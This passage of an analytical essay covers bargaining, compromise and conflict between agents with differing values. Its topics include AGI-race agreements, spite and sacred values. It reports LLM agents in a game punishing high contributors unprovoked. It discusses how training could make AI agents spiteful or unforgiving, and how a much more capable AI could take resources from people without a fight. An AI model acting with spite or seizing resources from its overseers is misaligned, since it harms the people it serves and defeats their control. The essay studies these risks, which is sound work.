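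Suppose they agree instead to remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They keep some of every species and replace some animals with robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik suggests that each side might value this at about 60, which is better than a 50% chance of getting 100.

If we plot every possible deal on a graph, with each side's payoff on its own axis, the best deals form a curve that runs from total victory for one side to total victory for the other. A straight line between the same two points shows what each side gets on average from a winner-takes-all contest at different odds. Both sides do better with a compromise than with the contest wherever the curve lies outside the line.

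When the three pairs of rivals divide the land, the curve bulges outward for square-root values, coincides with the straight line for proportional values, and bends inward for squared values. Tomasik thinks agents with squared values are rare, but gives the example of one that values a happy brain at the square of its size. Such an agent would rather have a 50% chance of using all the available matter than a guarantee of half.

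The curve shows which deals are possible but doesn't determine which one the agents will choose. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, and the best deals follow the formula

E = 100 − W²/100,

where E is the ecologists' payoff and W is the welfarists'. The contest is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists, so each side needs at least that much from a deal. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, chooses the deal for which the two sides' gains over the contest, multiplied together, are largest. Here it gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both gain, but the stronger side still gets far more. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect power in this way, whatever we think of the two sides' causes.

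Agents with proportional values can also gain by trading, like the earlier pair that needed different types of server. In another of Tomasik's examples, an agent that makes paperclips gives its rival stars in return for planets that contain iron, and the rival uses the stars to power simulations of happy lives. But if one agent wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and both need the same materials, they have nothing to trade. A guaranteed share of the materials is then worth as much to each agent as the same percentage chance of winning all of them.

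Even then, a better design may help. Suppose the paperclip maker has a two-thirds chance of winning and the staple maker has one third, and every staple can hold half a paperclip without using extra material. If they divide the materials 60:40, the paperclip maker gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 instead of an expected 0.67, and the staple maker gets 0.4 instead of an expected 0.33. The staple maker can ask for more than a third because it can offer to put paperclips in its staples.

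### Goals that can share the same resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. This is possible even when the best use of the resources according to one view is mostly worthless according to the other. Suppose one group values only bliss and another values mainly wisdom. If they divide 100 units of resources equally, each can get 50 units' worth of what it wants. If they instead use all 100 units to build one society whose members are 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each gets 90 units' worth.

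Similar goals may be less compatible than very different ones. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship rival gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia could both be happy with a temple in a protected forest. Annie and Bob can't share a temple, because they believe nobody can worship both gods at once.

The essay is less optimistic about trade between agents that don't discount the future and for whom value grows in proportion to resources. If each view's ideal is very specific, a mixture may be poor by both standards. Suppose a unit of resources now produces 10 units of bliss or 10 of wisdom, or 8 of each if a society aims at both. Aiming at both gives each group 8 per unit of resources, while splitting the resources evenly gives each group 5. Now suppose technology raises the output to 1,000 for a society that aims at one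 goal, but only to 100 of each for a society that aims at both. Splitting the resources then gives each group 500 per unit and aiming at both gives only 100, so better technology makes both groups richer but removes most of their reason to build anything together.

Agents with proportional values may be rare now, but they could control much of the spending in a rich world. Suppose an agent values r units spent on its own comfort at 10√r and r units spent on statues of itself at 0.01r. It will spend its first 250,000 units on comfort and the rest on statues, because after that point an extra unit spent on statues is worth more to it than one spent on comfort. It will therefore spend 75% of a budget of one million units on statues, and 99.75% of a budget of 100 million. Forethought argues on similar grounds that very rich agents will spend most of their resources on the goals whose returns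 diminish most slowly, whether or not those goals are altruistic.

This gives such agents less reason to trade, but no reason to fight. The second pair of rivals still preferred an even split to any fight that destroyed something. They lack the extra protection of a valuable trading relationship to lose. They may still be able to trade if one cares more about nearby stars and the other about distant ones, or if one wants its resources sooner.

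### Deals made before anyone is ahead

Drawing lots gives one agent everything. Risk-averse agents can do better by promising, before the winner is known, to share the winnings. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to a race between the United States and China to develop AI that would let the winner control nearly all future resources.

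In its main example, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each side values resources by their logarithm, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Having 10,000 units is worth 4 and having 1 unit is worth 0, so an even chance of winning is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units.

The next table shows how many guaranteed units each side would need before it preferred a deal to the race, and how many units would be left to bargain over.

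| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to the race as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. They also have a reason to settle early. Suppose the odds are even today, but tomorrow's news will give one side or the other a 90% chance of winning. Either way, the amount left over will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. The essay proves that, in this model, waiting never increases the expected amount left over, whatever today's odds. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it enough to settle now.

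The result depends on how much the two sides dislike risk. If twice the resources were worth twice as much to each side, an even chance of winning would be worth about 5,000 units to each, the same as an even split, so splitting would save them only what the race would have used up. The result is in some tension with Forethought's earlier argument that such proportional goals will matter more as agents get richer. Early deals look most promising if the people or AIs making them still care mainly about avoiding a terrible outcome.

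Enforcement is the other difficulty, because a side that becomes able to take everything will have a strong reason to break its promise. One proposal is for the two sides to gain power at the same pace, so that neither can win by a single breach and each can retaliate against small breaches. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that both sides remained vulnerable to nuclear attack. Another proposal is a short-term agreement that the sides renew later, but they might then race to be stronger when it expires.

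People may also sign away resources before they understand what those resources are worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. The essay suggests limits on how much anyone can commit, and rules for cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made. It expresses uncertainty about whether a deal between great powers could work, but more hope than doubt.

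### Exact opposition and spite

In all the cases so far, both agents would have been better off without the losses from fighting. This isn't true of agents with exactly opposed goals, because every change that one likes is equally bad for the other. Suppose A wants as many trees as possible, B wants as few as possible, and neither cares about anything else. Then no settlement is better for both of them than a fight.

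But fighting isn't better for both agents than settling, either. If a fight would leave 500 trees on average, and each additional tree matters equally to the agents, an agreement to keep exactly 500 suits both just as well as fighting. If both also care slightly about something that a fight would damage, such as their own computers, they will prefer the agreement. Two agents that want the same land aren't exactly opposed, because both lose if it burns.

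Spite can put agents in opposition even when their material interests would allow a deal. Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own satisfaction. It might be spiteful toward everyone, toward members of one group, or only toward agents it thinks have wronged it.

We can add spite to the earlier bargaining example, in which a fight over a prize of 1 was worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Suppose each agent's payoff is now its own material gain minus s times the other's. The weight s is 0 for an agent without spite and 1 for an agent that values the other's loss as much as an equal gain of its own.

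| Spite of both agents (s) | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B lets A have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

When s is 0.5, the bargaining range is only a third as wide as before. When s is 1, both agents take the adversarial stance of maximising their lead, and no division is better for both than fighting. When s is above 1, they prefer to fight.

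If only A is spiteful, with s at 1, the two agents can still agree on any share for A between 0.625 and 0.75. So ruling out every deal takes either two moderately spiteful agents or one that cares only about harming the other. An agent that cares only about harm accepts only deals that leave the other worse off than a fight would, and the other has no reason to accept those.

An agent can have similar preferences without malice. Forethought mentions someone who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Two rivals with that goal can't both succeed, and destroying the other's art helps each of them as much as making more.

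### Refusing to forgive or to respect others' claims

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. If two such agents are dividing a prize, and one insists on 60% while the other insists on 50%, they will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments. Advice to commit more carefully would not help, because nobody chose to commit.

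Some goals consist in violating other agents' claims. Suppose an agent wants to steal for the sake of stealing. Giving it the goods wouldn't satisfy it, because accepting a gift isn't stealing, so the victim can't offer it anything it wants. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose wouldn't give this agent a reason to cooperate. Good locks could still stop it, and a high chance of being caught could deter it, because it may want to remain free to steal later.

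Very few possible goals are about theft as such, but an agent with an ordinary goal may still steal when it expects to get away with it. A paperclip maker with legal rights can buy wire, but it can make more paperclips if it also takes unguarded wire. It can't easily negotiate payment for leaving the wire alone, because asking would reveal that it planned to steal it. A bargain with an agent that has an ordinary goal is therefore possible, but someone may still need to guard against theft.

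### Sacred values

Offering people more money to give up something they regard as sacred can make a deal less attractive to them. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Israeli and Palestinian participants on issues that each group considered sacred. Material incentives to compromise increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values.

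The second finding suggests that sacred values can change what counts as an acceptable offer without ruling out every deal. Tomasik similarly concludes that people may exchange one sacred value for another when they would refuse money. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on the will to fight, says that business-like negotiations with the most devoted fighters would probably fail. It adds, however, that ordinary calculations about power and resources may play a large part in such conflicts. *Reframing Sacred Values* explores ways of describing a dispute that could make concessions easier.

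Sacred values also weaken the case for the coin toss, which assumes that an agent cares about its chance of getting the holy site. A believer may think that gambling for the site would dishonour it, and so refuse even a toss with favourable odds. An AI agent could inherit such a value from its user or from human writing, though we can't learn from experiments on people how strongly it would hold the value.

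### How training might produce these preferences

Training can produce a spiteful AI even if nobody intends it to. Suppose developers train agents in pairs and keep whichever scores higher. An agent can either gain 2 points or reduce its rival's score by 3. Harming the rival gives it the larger lead, so this training favours agents that aim to harm their rivals. If the developers instead selected agents by their own scores alone, gaining 2 points would be better. The effect should also weaken in a large contest, because harming one of 99 rivals does little to help an agent finish first.

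Macé and colleagues describe three other ways for spite to develop:

- It may make an agent's threats believable, so that others give in. Games like chicken could reward this.
- An agent may copy it from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
- An agent may learn a useful rule, such as punishing cheats, and apply it too widely.

Developers could find it hard to notice that agents would punish a defection forever. If this threat keeps all the agents cooperating during training, none of them carries out the punishment, and training gives them no reason to learn a milder response. After release, a single late message could set off a punishment that the developers have never seen.

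Some language model agents have punished others in ways that resemble spite. In experiments reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed to a common pool and could then punish each other. Some punished the highest contributors from the first round, before anyone had wronged them. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors instead. These punishment patterns were a secondary observation in the study. The agents that punished high contributors seemed to react to whichever contribution stood out most, so they may have misunderstood the game. A better test would let an agent choose between 5 points for both players and 5 for itself with nothing for the other. A spiteful agent would choose the second, even though it gains nothing by doing so.

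The Center on Long-Term Risk considers pure spite and complete unforgivingness "prima facie quite unlikely". This seems right, because most tasks don't reward harm for its own sake, and even among people, who evolved in competition with each other, a wish to harm everyone is rare. Developers can also reduce the risk by scoring agents on their own results, training them on fewer zero-sum games, and removing examples of pointless revenge.

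Milder forms are harder to dismiss. The center regards the pure cases as the ends of a spectrum that also includes a taste for risk. The wish to punish wrongdoers is very common, and a review that Macé and colleagues cite finds that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. A model that learns from people could learn this too. The bargaining example shows that spite well short of the extreme can eliminate most of the deals both sides would accept, which makes private information or a clash of commitments more likely to cause a fight.

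Macé and colleagues aren't confident that their remedies would work on an AI whose goals have already gone wrong. Changes to early training may not affect the goals an AI ends up with. Developers also need to distinguish spite from justified punishment, since an agent that never retaliates is easy to exploit. So there is a good case for avoiding training that rewards harm to rivals, but less reason to expect this to be enough.

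### Domination without a fight

Peace doesn't guarantee that both sides do well. Suppose A would win a fight over the prize with a probability of 0.99, and the damage from fighting would be 0.001 for A and 0.01 for B. By the earlier formula, both sides prefer a deal to fighting if A's share is between 0.989 and 1. B may therefore give up nearly all of the future it wanted just to avoid the damage from a fight it would probably lose. This outcome is still efficient, because the agents never fight.

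A may not need B's agreement if it can take what it wants before B can fight or bargain. This can happen without hostility, as with the beetles in the cleared rainforest. For people facing a much more capable AI, the absence of war would therefore be poor evidence that things had gone well.

How much the weaker side loses depends partly on what it wants. Tomasik points out that someone who wants one immortal copy of herself, or who wants humanity to survive on Earth, needs only a tiny part of the resources in space. Forethought argues that a small share of resources could give people with easily satisfied views nearly everything they value. A side that values every additional resource equally would lose almost everything if it received the same small share.

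A side with a small chance of winning can still have some bargaining power. In the race between two great powers, a leader with a 99% chance of winning would give up as many as 880 of the 10,000 units to remove the 1% risk of losing. If the leader valued every unit equally, it would give up only about 100. When the other side has no chance of winning, the leader has no reason to give up anything, unless it cares what happens to the other side or is still bound by an earlier agreement.
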